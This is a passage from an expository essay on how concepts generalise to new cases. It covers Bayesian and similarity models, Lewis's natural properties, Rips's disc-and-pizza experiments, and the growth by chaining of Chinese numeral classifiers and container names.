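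This result is impressive because it derives the shape of the curve from ignorance about the range, not from anything peculiar to beetles or birds. But it assumes that harmful beetles form an unbroken region in the space the bird already uses. If that space placed green things examined before 2050 next to blue things examined later, the same derivation would have the bird generalise from the green emeralds to the blue ones. Shepard's law describes how generalisation should decline with distance, but the distances still have to come from Quine's innate standard.

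### Several examples and many possible extensions

Shepard's derivation starts from a single example. In 2001, psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several examples and to concepts that aren't regions of a space. Their learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the concept's extension, each with a *prior probability*, which is how likely the learner considers it before seeing any examples. The learner then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the chance that the concept applies to a new case is the total updated probability of the hypotheses that include that case.

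If someone picks each example at random from the concept's extension, a hypothesis h that has |h| members and includes all n examples gives them a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. As examples accumulate, the smaller of these hypotheses therefore become more probable relative to the larger ones. Suppose a child's neighbourhood has 20 animals, including ten dogs, five of which are terriers. The child hears "dog" used for a terrier and considers three equally likely meanings: terrier, dog and animal.

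| Possible meaning | Members | Probability after one terrier | Probability after three terriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 5 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Dog | 10 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Animal | 20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

After one terrier, the chance that the word applies to a greyhound is 0.29 + 0.14, or 0.43. After three, it falls to 0.12, because three terriers in a row would be a coincidence if the word meant any dog. People do generalise more narrowly after several similar examples. Exemplar models have trouble explaining this, since each new terrier adds to a greyhound's summed similarity to the remembered dogs.

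Two children could see the same three terriers, hear the same answers, and reasonably reach different conclusions about the greyhound, depending on how the terriers were chosen. If a child had pointed to three animals at random and asked whether each was a "dog", it would be a coincidence that all three were terriers, and this would not be evidence about the word's meaning. All three meanings would keep a probability of one third, and the chance that the greyhound is a "dog" would be two thirds.

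In the model, the hypotheses "green" and "grue" both include every emerald in the notebook, so if their extensions are equally large, they make the evidence equally probable. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative probability unchanged. A gemologist who began by thinking "green" a thousand times as likely as "grue" will still think so after a million such emeralds, and one who began with the opposite opinion will keep it too. The preference for green comes entirely from the prior probabilities, which the model doesn't determine. Learners can use the model to work out what to conclude from their starting opinions, but a new case has a single correct probability only if some starting opinions are better than others.

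The model may also need similarity to supply its hypotheses. Poth (2022) argues in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* that Tenenbaum and Griffiths's account should complement similarity-based explanations rather than replace them.

### Natural properties

Entrenchment and innate similarity both explain the preference for green by facts about us. The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, looked for the explanation in the things themselves. He agreed with Goodman that sharing properties doesn't make things similar if every class of things counts as a property. But he thought that a small minority of properties are *natural*, that sharing these does make things similar, and that they also help determine what things cause. "Natural" here means the opposite of "arbitrary" or "gerrymandered", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's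 *Natural Properties* warns against reading it as "untouched by humans".

On Lewis's view, naturalness comes in degrees. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* illustrates this by contrasting being negatively charged, which may be perfectly natural, with being either negatively charged or part of a spoon, which is much less natural. Colours fall somewhere in between. Lewis doubted that they were among the world's basic properties, but he considered blue much more natural than grue.

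Lewis used this ranking to explain how words and thoughts get their content. An interpretation of what someone means has to fit what they say and do, but many absurd interpretations can fit too. He therefore added that, other things being equal, the better interpretation is the one that assigns properties that are more natural. On this view, the foreign word whose teacher pointed to grass and limes means green, unless the speakers do something that fits grue better.

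Lewis applied the same idea to the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about arithmetic. *Quaddition* gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. The puzzle is what makes it true that a pupil who has only ever added numbers below that bound means addition by "+". Perhaps nothing in the pupil's mind or behaviour does, since someone faced with huge numbers might give up. Lewis answered that addition is a way of going on doing the same thing, while quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so the pupil means addition by default. A pupil could mean quaddition, but only deliberately.

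Of the answers so far, only this one allows a new case to have a correct verdict that nothing in the learner's past use, senses or expectations determines. But it relies on a single ranking, which may not be able to do every job philosophers have given it. Dorr and Hawthorne's notes *Natural Properties* (2011) list these jobs, which include explaining similarity, picking out the laws of nature and measuring how simply we can define a property in terms of the perfectly natural ones. A definition of green in terms of fundamental physics would be extremely long, since many different surfaces look green. A definition of grue would be longer still, because it would add blue and a date, but the difference in length might be small compared with that between the definitions of green and electric charge.

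Some philosophers want to do without the ranking. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham try to give accounts of laws, counterfactuals and reference that don't need perfectly natural properties. Even if Lewis was right, his theory settles what "green" means more firmly than it settles what to expect of emeralds. It allows for a world where miners start finding blue emeralds in 2050, and Lewis would need a further argument to show that a reasonable person should expect not to live in one.

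The philosopher Alex Byrne starts from particular resemblances instead of a ranking of all properties. Blue and yellow share countless gerrymandered features that purple lacks, such as being either blue or yellow. Yet Byrne says that blue is more similar to purple than to yellow in a genuine respect. That is hard to dispute, and the example makes it difficult to maintain that all respects are equally good.

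However, Byrne's distinction doesn't explain what makes a respect genuine. People arrange hues in a circle, with purple between blue and red, although blue and red light are near opposite ends of the spectrum. At least part of the resemblance between blue and purple therefore seems to come from human vision, in which case Byrne's example fits Quine's theory as well as Lewis's. Genuine respects can also conflict. Byrne's distinction would exclude grue, but it gives no basis for choosing between size and shade, which are both genuine.

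### Artefacts, games and moral concepts

Emeralds are a favourable case for the idea that nature privileges some respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests and actions. Games fit this description poorly because they consist largely of people's interests and actions. Close resemblance isn't enough to make a group a natural kind. In *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, Slater and Borghini point out that a factory can produce identical widgets without creating a natural kind.

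But people also make successful predictions about things they have made. If one kettle of a certain model leaks, others may well leak too. In *Inductive Kinds*, the philosopher John Pollock groups natural kinds with artefact kinds that work similarly, and suggests that we form a new kind when we notice that objects cluster in their properties. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, goes further and argues that we should treat social kinds like natural ones if they matter for explanation or prediction. Money is a plausible example. Economists could investigate whether a new digital token affects prices and saving as other money does, and their findings would give us a good reason to call it money or not to.

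It is less clear that *game* would qualify. Knowing only that something is a game tells us little about whether it has rules, opponents or a winner, so there may be few predictions for a new case to confirm or contradict. Narrower concepts support more predictions. For example, a regulator deciding whether to treat a share-trading app like a casino can check whether its users lose money and control as gamblers do. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as allowing that facts about the world can make a class relevant to some purpose, though no set of classes is relevant to every purpose. On this reading, the regulator's question can have a correct answer even if there is no correct answer to whether the app is a game.

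Moral concepts are harder, because people disagree about the purposes too. A passage quoted in *natural kinds* argues that moral concepts don't work like scientific ones. Someone whose experiences were all illusory, such as a brain in a vat, would know almost nothing about the kinds of things in the world, but it isn't obvious that they would be equally bad at acquiring moral wisdom. If this argument is right, we can't expect to discover what cruelty is the way chemists discovered what water is.

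This doesn't exclude privileged respects in ethics, since we don't discover addition through the senses either, and Lewis thought it was more natural than quaddition. His theory could dismiss a concept like *cruel before 2050 and kind afterwards*. But suppose people learn *exploitation* from cases where an employer both harms and deceives workers, and then meet an employer who harms workers with their full and informed consent. Neither harm nor deception is a gerrymandered respect, so to decide whether the new case is exploitation, people would have to argue about which of the two made the original cases wrong.

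## A disc between a coin and a pizza: when similarity and membership disagree

A thing can resemble the members of one category but belong to another, as whales do. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips tried to show that ordinary people's judgements of similarity and membership can also disagree. If people extend concepts by resemblance, they should put a new thing in whichever category they find it more similar to. Rips looked for things that people would put in one category despite finding them more similar to another.

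In the best-known case, people estimated the size of the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they had seen. They then imagined a round object exactly halfway between the two in size, so someone who had answered 1 inch and 5 inches imagined one 3 inches across. Some people said whether the object was more similar to a quarter or to a pizza, and others said which it was more likely to be. They knew only its size and how Rips had arrived at it.

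People who judged membership generally chose the pizza. Accounts differ about the people who judged similarity. Stewart and Chater, in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, report that they judged the object more similar to the quarter, while the psychologist James Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, reports that they found it about equally similar to both. On either account, greater similarity to a pizza doesn't explain why people classified the object as one.

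Rips attributed this result to people's knowledge of how much each category can vary. The mint makes all quarters the same size, so a 3-inch disc can't be a quarter, but it could be a very small pizza.

None of the three standard rules for classifying a new case makes the disc a pizza. Suppose someone remembers five quarters, all 1 inch across, and five pizzas of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 14 inches. A 3-inch disc is 2 inches wider than the average quarter and 6.8 inches narrower than the average pizza, so the prototype account classifies it as a quarter. The exemplar account does too, because the disc's summed similarity is 0.68 to the five quarters and only 0.14 to the five pizzas, nearly all of it from the smallest. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a tie, because the disc differs by 2 inches from both the quarters and the smallest pizza.

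The answer changes if we ask how likely a pizza or a quarter is to be that size. The pizzas have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their average) of about 3 inches, so the disc is a little over two standard deviations below the average pizza. If wear gives quarters a standard deviation of a hundredth of an inch, the disc is 200 standard deviations above the average quarter.

### Creatures that change

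Rips also told people about a bird-like creature that came to look and act like an insect after accidental exposure to toxic waste. It later mated with one of its original kind and had normal, bird-like offspring. In another story, the same change was a natural part of growing up, and people judged the creature while it was still young and bird-like. The table gives approximate average answers on a scale from 1 (the bird-like kind) to 10 (the insect-like kind), with a midpoint of 5.5.

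| Creature | Which kind is it more typical of? | Which kind is it more likely to be? |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-like after the accident | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Bird-like now, insect-like as an adult | 3.2 | 5.8 |

In both rows, typicality follows how the creature looks, and membership falls on the other side of the midpoint, but not far from it. When researchers repeated the experiment with 32 Princeton students, membership after the accident again averaged close to the middle, at 4.8, because the students disagreed with each other. Twelve systematically said that the creature had changed kind, and the other 20 said that it hadn't.

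Those students had answered both questions about every story, which may have led them to assume that the answers should differ. When each student answered only one of the questions, judgments of membership closely followed judgments of typicality. Of the 32 students who judged only membership, 19 consistently went by appearance and behaviour, and 8 consistently kept the accident victims in their original kind. In a further experiment, 37 of 46 students went by appearance and behaviour even though the story mentioned the offspring, and 46 of 47 did so when it didn't. People do sometimes judge similarity and membership differently, but the effect is much less robust than its fame suggests.

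The psychologist Frank Keil (1989) had found a clearer pattern in children. In one of his stories, as JoVE describes it, people turned a raccoon step by step into something exactly like a skunk, black with a white stripe and with implanted glands to make it smell. Kindergarteners mostly said that it was now a skunk, and fourth-graders that it was still a raccoon. When Keil told similar stories about artefacts, such as a tyre made into a shoe, even the older children generally accepted that the thing had become something else. So the older children had learned that an animal's looks are poor evidence of its kind when somebody has tampered with them, rather than a general rule that things never change kind.

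Adults don't always judge as the fourth-graders did. Hampton described a creature that was the offspring of two zebras but, after an experimental diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the people he asked agreed that it was really a zebra. Perhaps a diet seems to alter an animal more deeply than paint and surgery do because it works from the inside, but the result still counts against the view that adults classify animals by parentage.

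### Reasoning aloud

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman (1994) repeated the disc experiment and found that similarity and membership disagreed only when people had to reason aloud as they decided. People who simply gave an answer tended to classify the object by similarity. The disagreement also depended on a sparse description. If people are told only that the object is circular and has a certain diameter, they can reason only about its size. If they are also told that it is silver-coloured, their judgments of membership match similarity again, and they call it a quarter.

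Smith and Sloman explained this by distinguishing features necessary for membership, such as the size of a quarter, from merely characteristic ones, such as its colour. On their view, people can classify by a rule about necessary features, but go back to using similarity when an object matches the characteristic features well. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* tested part of this with unfamiliar shapes that had both sorts of feature. People who had learned the categories classified the shapes by a necessary feature, contrary to what Smith and Sloman had suggested, but judged their similarity by the characteristic ones. The two judgements can therefore differ without a sparse description, at least when training has taught people which feature determines membership.

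The importance of reasoning aloud fits Hampton's suggestion, in *Rules and similarity*, that the notion of a rule explains little unless we restrict it to beliefs that people hold explicitly, can share and use to justify what they do. Asking people to talk through a decision is a good way to bring out such beliefs. "Quarters are all one size" is easy to say and hard to argue with, so it is a better justification to give an experimenter than "it just seems more like a coin."

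Stewart and Chater replaced the coins and pizzas with circles that had a dot somewhere on the edge, and showed them to 64 students. The position of the dot determined the category. In one category the dots were close together (a standard deviation of 11 degrees), and in the other they were spread out (28 degrees). The test dot was in the middle of a 56-degree gap between the nearest members of the two categories. Half the students saw the training cases one at a time, and the rest saw them all together on a sheet of paper. Half of each group were also told that one category was more spread out, but not which one. The table shows how often students put the test dot in the more variable category.

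| Training cases | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 25% | 37% |
| All together | 51% | 74% |

Most students' choice of category reversed depending on how the training cases were presented and whether students knew to look for a difference in spread, even though the kinds of categories and the gap were the same. Stewart and Chater suggest that people can choose between comparing a new case with remembered ones and asking which category is more likely to have produced it. They also consider a simpler explanation. Students who saw the dots one at a time may not have noticed the difference in spread and may have assumed that the categories were equally variable. They would then have chosen the less variable category, whose average was nearer, even if they were estimating likelihoods.

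### Theories and weights

These results may mean that similarity never decided membership. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that people classify things using background theories about the world. If a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, we may conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, even though probably nobody has stored "jumps into pools in clothes" as a feature of drunk people.

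On this view, resemblance is mostly a by-product. Raccoons look alike because they share ancestors and a biology, and their looks are useful evidence of what they are until someone alters their appearance. Hampton, who rejects the view as a general account, illustrates it with medicine. Doctors often begin with a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms, and some patients are borderline because they have only some of the symptoms. Once researchers find the cause, such as an infection, doctors can test for it instead of comparing symptoms. A patient can still be a doubtful case, but the doubt is now about whether the infection is present, which has an answer even if the doctor can't find it.

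Theories also seem to cover cases that similarity does not. People know that raccoons have baby raccoons and horses have foals, and they will expect a newly discovered species to have young of its own kind too. Asplin (1998) considers this ability a problem for models of categorisation that are not theory-based. A defender of resemblance could answer that the new species is similar to raccoons and horses in being an animal, but that answer relies entirely on one abstract similarity, and the new species may look like nothing anyone has seen.

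On the other reading, membership still follows similarity, but similarity also depends on things that people can't see. Suppose it depends on appearance, behaviour and parentage, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. After the accident, the creature differs from birds in appearance and behaviour, so its distance from them is w₁ + w₂. It differs from insects only in parentage, a distance of w₃. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it is closer to insects (0.2 against 0.8). If they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it is closer to birds (0.4 against 0.6). People might use something like the first set of weights to judge typicality and the second to judge membership. The 12 students who said that the creature had changed kind would then differ from the other 20 only in their weights.

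This works well for parentage, because a creature has parents just as it has wings. It works less well for the disc, because a single disc has a size but no spread of sizes, so it can't be compared with a coin in variability. Defenders of exemplar models instead let similarity fall off at a different rate for each category. In the earlier example, suppose an inch of difference counts five times as much as before when people compare the disc with quarters, and the same as before when they compare it with pizzas. The quarters' summed similarity then falls from 0.68 to about 0.0002, and the model classifies the disc as a pizza.

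Some independent evidence suggests that people adjust this rate. Koen Lamberts taught people two families of drawn faces, then told them that each new face was the brother, or the cousin, of one they had seen. People generalised more narrowly for brothers, presumably because they expected brothers to look more alike.

### What could refute the similarity account

If we may choose the weights after seeing the verdicts, no verdict can count against similarity, as Hahn and Chater warned. Hampton agrees that a broad enough notion of similarity is empty. In his example, *things to take on a camping trip* are all similar in being good to have when camping, but this doesn't explain how anyone decides what to pack.

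Hampton accepts that if a category consists of whatever is similar enough to its prototype, one thing can't be more similar to the prototype than another and yet less likely to belong. To test whether ordinary categories meet this condition, he compared typicality ratings with membership judgements for about 30 items in each of 17 categories. For *sport*, membership almost always rose with typicality. For *fish*, many items were judged to be members more often or less often than their typicality predicted. Some of the exceptions across the categories were things that people had barely heard of, such as the single-celled organism *Euglena*, but *fish* appears to fail the test. Good and bad fits occurred among both natural kinds and artefacts, so the failures can't be explained simply by some concepts having a science behind them.

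A defender of similarity can reply that people were rating the wrong similarity. This reply has some support, because the split between similarity and membership judgments shrinks or disappears when experimenters ask people to take all the information into account, or to judge typicality "biologically speaking". But a person told to compare two animals biologically has more or less been told which respect decides the animals' kind, and Goodman would say that the comparison then adds nothing.

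Rips and Allan Collins (1993) provided a case where the reply is more convincing. They showed people a chart of 100 daily high temperatures from February and August, with one peak for each month and few days in between. People rated temperatures in the middle as most similar to the set, but thought temperatures near the peaks most likely to belong to it. Summed similarity to the individual days is also highest near the peaks. The exemplar account therefore predicts the membership judgements but not the similarity ratings, which suggests that a rating of how similar one thing is to a whole category doesn't measure its summed similarity to the members.

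The drawback of this defence is that a disagreement between the answers to the two questions no longer refutes the exemplar account. The account can still fail in other ways, provided its numbers come from something other than the disputed verdicts. In a second experiment, Stewart and Chater changed the relative spread of two categories of rectangles and ellipses, and the answers shifted in a way that neither exemplar models nor models based on likelihood could explain. Experiments can therefore refute particular versions of the similarity account, and some versions have had trouble explaining such results, but no experiment can refute the general claim that membership follows similarity in some respects, with some weights.

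The general claim that people rely on theories is just as unconstrained, since we could credit almost any verdict to a theory. People also classify in ways that no sensible theory would support, which is evidence for the similarity account. Hampton found that people may agree that a blackboard is school furniture and that school furniture is furniture, but deny that a blackboard is furniture. In another of his studies, 80% of one group considered tree houses to be buildings, while everyone in a second group considered them to be dwellings that are not buildings. Shifting comparisons easily explain such results, since a blackboard, for example, has more in common with other things in a classroom than with sofas. These results fit the modest claim in *The role of similarity in categorization* that similarity can be constrained enough to explain many categories at least partly.

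None of this settles what the disc or the creature is. The mint's specifications rule out a 3-inch quarter, however similar to a quarter people find the disc. But they don't make the disc a pizza. It might be a coaster, and people called it a pizza only because Rips offered them two choices. It isn't clear that even complete information about the creature would produce a single answer.

Tobia et al. (2017) found something similar with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Philosophers have mostly said that it isn't water. Ordinary people used two opposing criteria for membership rather than hidden composition alone, and context affected which verdict they gave. Tobia et al. found the same with genetically modified organisms and among graduate students at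 elite universities, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come from ignorance of chemistry or the strangeness of the example.

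## Chinese numeral classifiers: how a category grows and drifts case by case

When speakers of a language decide which category a new thing belongs to, they give later speakers another example to learn from, whereas people's verdicts on Rips's disc had no effect on quarters or pizzas. A category can therefore move far from its original cases, even if each new member is put in the category it fits best. Chinese is a good language for studying this because its speakers have to put a new thing into a category before they can count it.

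Mandarin requires a word called a *numeral classifier* between a number and a noun, and the choice of classifier depends on what the noun refers to. In *sān liàng chē* ("three cars"), the classifier is *liàng*. English has something similar in "three sheets of paper", but only for some nouns.

| Classifier | What it typically goes with |
|---|---|
| *liàng* | vehicles |
| *tiáo* | long objects |
| *zhī* | some animals |
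| *míng* | people |
| *zūn* | a few huge metal objects, such as cannons and Buddhist statues |
| *gè* | almost anything |

Speakers can often choose between several classifiers for the same noun. A goat can take *zhī*, the livestock classifier *tóu*, *tiáo* or the general *gè*, as Kali and Kodner (2022) point out in *Language Acquisition, Neutral Change, and Diachronic Trends in Noun Classifiers*. When blogs and "netizens" (regular internet users) appeared around 2000, people started counting blogs with *gè* and netizens with *míng*, without any authority deciding this in advance.

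### Radial categories

The linguist George Lakoff argued in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987) that such categories grow by *chaining*. A new member joins because it resembles an existing member, not necessarily an original one. The Japanese classifier *hon*, for example, typically goes with long thin things such as pencils, sticks and trees. It also goes with martial arts contests with swords, and with injections, which need a long thin needle. A sword contest and an injection have almost nothing in common, but each is linked to the central examples. Lakoff called such a category *radial* because its chains spread out from a centre.

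Lakoff's most famous example comes from Dyirbal, an Aboriginal language of Australia, in which the word *balan* goes before nouns for women, fire and dangerous things, among others. He used the linguist R. M. W. Dixon's fieldwork to trace the links. The sun takes *balan* because in myth it is a woman. Fire takes it because fire is hot like the sun, and a stinging caterpillar takes it because its sting feels like sunburn.

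Family resemblance describes how the members of a finished category overlap, while chaining is a claim about how they joined it. The links in Dyirbal also connect members in different respects (a myth, heat, a kind of pain), so no single set of weights is likely to place a woman close to a caterpillar. This makes the explanation hard to test, because a linguist who already knows that caterpillars go with the sun can look for a respect that connects them. The explanation would be more convincing if linguists could use it to predict a new member's category before looking.

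### New nouns from 1951 to 2003

Habibi, Kemp and Xu (2020), in *Chaining and the growth of linguistic categories*, tried to predict which classifiers Chinese speakers would give to new nouns. They took a large list of noun-classifier pairs from web pages and searched Google's collection of digitised Chinese books for the year each pair first appeared. After they removed rare pairs and nouns with no one-word English translation, 8,371 pairs remained, covering 4,045 nouns and 127 classifiers. For each year from 1951, a model used the pairs from earlier years to predict that year's new pairs, which were then added to its training cases.

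To measure similarity, Habibi and colleagues used *word2vec*, a program that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity of two nouns was exp(−d²), where d is the straight-line distance between their lists. The researchers translated the nouns into English and used lists made from English text. In Chinese text, classifiers stand right next to nouns, so the words for two vehicles would get similar lists partly because both follow *liàng*, the classifier the model has to predict.

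Habibi and colleagues tested 13 models based on the three standard rules. Ten were nearest-neighbour models, which gave the new noun the most common classifier among the k nouns closest to it, for each k from 1 to 10. Two were exemplar models, one with a fixed rate at which similarity fell with distance and one that adjusted this rate to fit earlier years. The last was a prototype model, which updated each classifier's average as nouns joined. The researchers ran each model twice, once treating all classifiers as equally likely beforehand and once favouring each in proportion to how many different nouns it already had.

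Guessing at random would be right 1.6% of the time, and always choosing the classifier with the most nouns was right 29.6% of the time. The exemplar model with the fixed rate and the preference for large classifiers did best, and it stayed ahead of the prototype model throughout the period. The nearest-neighbour models improved as they consulted more neighbours, but none did as well as the prototype model. Even the best model was wrong more often than right, so its lead over always choosing the largest classifier was modest.

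| New noun | Year | Speakers' classifier | Best model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| netizen | 2001 | *míng* (people) | *míng* |
| blog | 2003 | *gè* (general) | *gè* |
| merger | 1998 | *zōng* (business transactions) | *qǐ* (events) |
| internet post | 1999 | *piān* (pieces of writing) | *míng* (people) |
| aircraft model | 1997 | *kuǎn* (designs) | *wèi* (people) |

The merger counts as an error, although *qǐ* is a sensible choice for it, because each prediction is scored against one recorded answer. This makes a model look worse than it is when the language allows several. The last two errors are real, and how similarity was measured may explain them. In English a "post" can be a job and a "model" can be a person, so the lists of numbers for these words would reflect those uses too. The respects in which the nouns were compared came from how people write English, without anyone choosing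 them, and included some resemblances that no Chinese speaker would notice.

The exemplar model's lead over the prototype model also needs checking, because the exemplar model counted a category's size twice. It summed a new noun's similarity to each noun in the category, then multiplied the sum by the number of nouns. Suppose a classifier with 200 nouns has an average similarity of 0.1 to a new noun, and one with 20 nouns has an average of 0.5. The sums are 20 and 10, so the larger classifier is already ahead, and multiplying makes them 4,000 and 200. The prototype model counted size only once. *Infinite Mixture Chaining* (Yu and Xu, 2025) used average similarity on the same data, which gave large classifiers no such advantage, and the exemplar model still predicted better than the prototype model.

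All these models did at least as well when they counted each noun once, no matter how often it appeared in print. Unlike GPT-J, people also seem to count each word once when they turn adjectives into nouns.

These results don't refute Lakoff, because an average is a poor stand-in for what he meant by a centre. The average of pencils, sword contests and injections might be a point with nothing near it. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a fair test would need a better model of radial categories. They also separate chaining from the idea that a category has a centre, which Lakoff had combined. A category could grow by chaining, adding things similar to randomly chosen members, and end up as a sprawling network with no centre. In a simulation with three categories on a square, exemplar categories spread over larger areas than prototype categories, and categories were most compact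 when their prototypes stayed fixed at the starting points.

### Bottles and jars

Container names give more direct evidence that history matters. The psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) showed photographs of 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin. The three groups sorted the containers by similarity in much the same way but named them very differently. Going by the most common name for each object, English had 7 categories, Spanish 15 and Mandarin 5. So the resemblances that all three groups could see did not determine the boundaries between the named categories.

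Malt and colleagues also found containers that did not much resemble their category as a whole but closely resembled one or two of its members. Sloman, Malt and Fridman (2001) showed that a nearest-neighbour rule accounted well for the English names. Chaining would produce this pattern, but neither study used information about which containers came first.

Xu, Regier and Malt (2015), in *Semantic chaining and efficient communication*, dated each container by searching American English books from 1800 to 2000 for phrases such as "baby bottle" and taking the year in which the phrase became noticeably more frequent. They then went through the containers in that order and predicted each one's name from the earlier ones. In all three languages, the nearest-neighbour rule predicted names better than both summed similarity and a rule that always chose the largest category. It did significantly worse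 on average across 100,000 random orderings.

In their reconstruction, "bottle" starts with the glass bottle (1801) and extends to the iodine bottle (1857), the aspirin bottle (1922), the baby bottle (1928), and later squeeze bottles (1942), detergent bottles (1954) and spray bottles (1962). These form several short chains around a few well-connected members, such as the iodine bottle and the baby bottle, instead of one long chain. The dates are rough, and those from American books are presumably less accurate for when containers reached kitchens in Argentina or China. Still, if order had played no part, it would be surprising for the real order to do better than the shuffled ones in all three languages.

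So the nearest-neighbour rule did best for containers and worst or nearly worst for classifiers. Habibi and colleagues say the reasons are not entirely clear. One possible reason is that the similarities between containers came from people sorting photographs into piles, while those between nouns came from text. Another is that Xu and colleagues' summed-similarity model may have given distant containers too much influence, because it took similarities directly from the piles and had no way to make them fall more steeply with distance.

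Chaining has to have limits if people are to understand each other. Someone who hears "bottle" has to guess which object the speaker means. Xu and colleagues measured the information lost as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the listener gives to the right object. The loss is 2 bits if p is 1/4 and 4 bits if p is 1/16. Listeners favour objects that resemble the rest of the category, so more information is lost when a category's members are less alike. For each language, they generated 100,000 artificial naming systems by random chaining, keeping the number and sizes of the categories the same. The real systems lost significantly less information than the artificial ones. It looks as though names spread by chaining, but speakers don't adopt every extension that a chain would allow.

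### Between one average and every example

A speaker who remembers every noun that goes with *gè* has a lot to remember, while one who remembers only their average has thrown most of the information away. Yu and Xu let a model divide a category's members into clusters and store only the centre of each. It chooses the clusters that minimise

(sum of squared distances from members to their cluster's centre) + λ × (number of clusters)

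where λ is the price of remembering one more centre. If λ is 0, every member gets its own cluster and we have the exemplar account. If λ is very large, there is one cluster and we have the prototype account. They call this an *infinite mixture* model because nobody sets a limit on the number of clusters, which can grow as the category does.

Consider again a category with training cases at 1, 2 and 9 on a line.

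| Clusters | Centres | Squared distances | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 4 | 9 + 4 + 25 = 38 | 38 + λ |
| two | 1.5 and 9 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 2λ |
| three | 1, 2 and 9 | 0 | 3λ |

Two clusters minimize the objective for any λ between 0.5 and 37.5. The model then represents the category as one cluster around 1.5 and another at 9, which describes it reasonably well.

This model predicted new nouns for the Chinese classifiers as well as the exemplar model did, while storing about half as much. Yu and Xu also predicted which nouns English verbs and adjectives would combine with between 1850 and 2000. For example, people began to "store" passwords as well as food. For adjectives, the exemplar model needed about four times as much memory as this model for nearly identical accuracy. For verbs, it needed more than 32 times as much and was less than one percentage point more accurate.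 Classifiers seem to be unusually hard to summarise, which fits Lakoff's description of them as collections of loosely linked groups.

An exemplar model and a cluster model could predict what speakers said equally well, so accurate prediction doesn't show what the speakers stored. The result still weakens the argument that people remember every case because exemplar models predict well. It also allows for categories with several centres, which neither a single average nor a plain list of members represents.

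### When the order of arrival decides

Suppose category A has one member at 0 on a line, category B has one at 10, and new cases appear at 4.5 and 6. Each new case joins the category of its nearest neighbour and then counts as a member.

| Comparison | 4.5 arrives first | 6 arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| With all current members | 4.5 joins A (4.5 from 0, 5.5 from 10), then 6 joins A (1.5 from 4.5, 4 from 10) | 6 joins B (4 from 10, 6 from 0), then 4.5 joins B (1.5 from 6, 4.5 from 0) |
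| With the original members only | 4.5 joins A, 6 joins B | 6 joins B, 4.5 joins A |

Two communities could start with the same training cases, meet the same two new things, and use the same rule and measure of similarity, yet disagree about both things without either making a mistake by its own standards. If the community that put both in A then meets more cases at 7.5, 8.5 and 9, in that order, those will all join A too, and A will have a member one step from B's original case.

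Changing the rule doesn't remove the effect of order. Suppose each new case joins the category whose average is nearer. If A absorbs 4.5 first, its average moves to 2.25, which is 3.75 from the case at 6, while B's average is 4 away, so 6 joins A too. If B absorbs 6 first, its average moves to 8, which is closer to 4.5 than 0 is, so 4.5 joins B too. Summed similarity gives the same results. Order matters because each newly classified case becomes a training case, whichever rule is used. This affects only cases that lie between the categories, since new cases at 1 and 9 would have gone to A and B in any order.

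"Referendum" was in roughly this position when it entered the Chinese vocabulary around 2000. In the word2vec lists, it is close to "employment", "funding" and "speech", which took the classifier *cì*, and to "extension" and "estimate", which took *xiàng*. It appeared with *cì*, which, under chaining, made the next new noun in that area a little more likely to take *cì* too.

### How a classifier loses its meaning

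Over centuries, steps like these can change what a classifier is for. According to Kali and Kodner, *gè* became the general classifier only under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). For about a thousand years before that, the general classifier was *méi*, which is now used for small objects shaped like needles or badges. Both words started with a narrow use.

Kali and Kodner think children may drive such changes without comparing resemblances. In their computer simulation, a child tracks the features of the nouns used with each classifier. If the child has heard N nouns with a classifier, a feature such as "long" counts as part of its meaning as long as fewer than N/ln N of those nouns lack it. This allows 6 exceptions among 20 nouns (30%), but only 21 among 100 (21%). A classifier that keeps gaining nouns can therefore lose a feature from its meaning even if the proportion of exceptions stays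 at 25%. Children who have dropped the feature use the classifier more freely, so the next generation hears still more exceptions.

In the simulations, classifiers tended to become more general over time, but they didn't disappear by chance, because children easily learn a word they hear with everything. Kali and Kodner suspect that adults' choices explain how a general classifier like *méi* loses that role. This account and chaining can both be true. Speakers may choose a classifier for a new noun by resemblance, and learners may later lose track of what the old nouns had in common. A record of which noun took which classifier in which year would look much the same under either account.

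### Boundaries that move without a chain

A category can also expand when nothing links its old members to new ones. The psychologist David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue part of the range. This share then fell in steps to 6% for some people and stayed at half for others. By the end, people who saw few blue dots called some shades blue that they had called purple at the start. Warning people about this, or paying them to be consistent, didn't prevent it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer shades blue.

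Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. In a study using 800 computer-generated faces, people began to see milder faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. They also found the effect with 240 research proposals, where people began to reject as unethical some they would have approved earlier.

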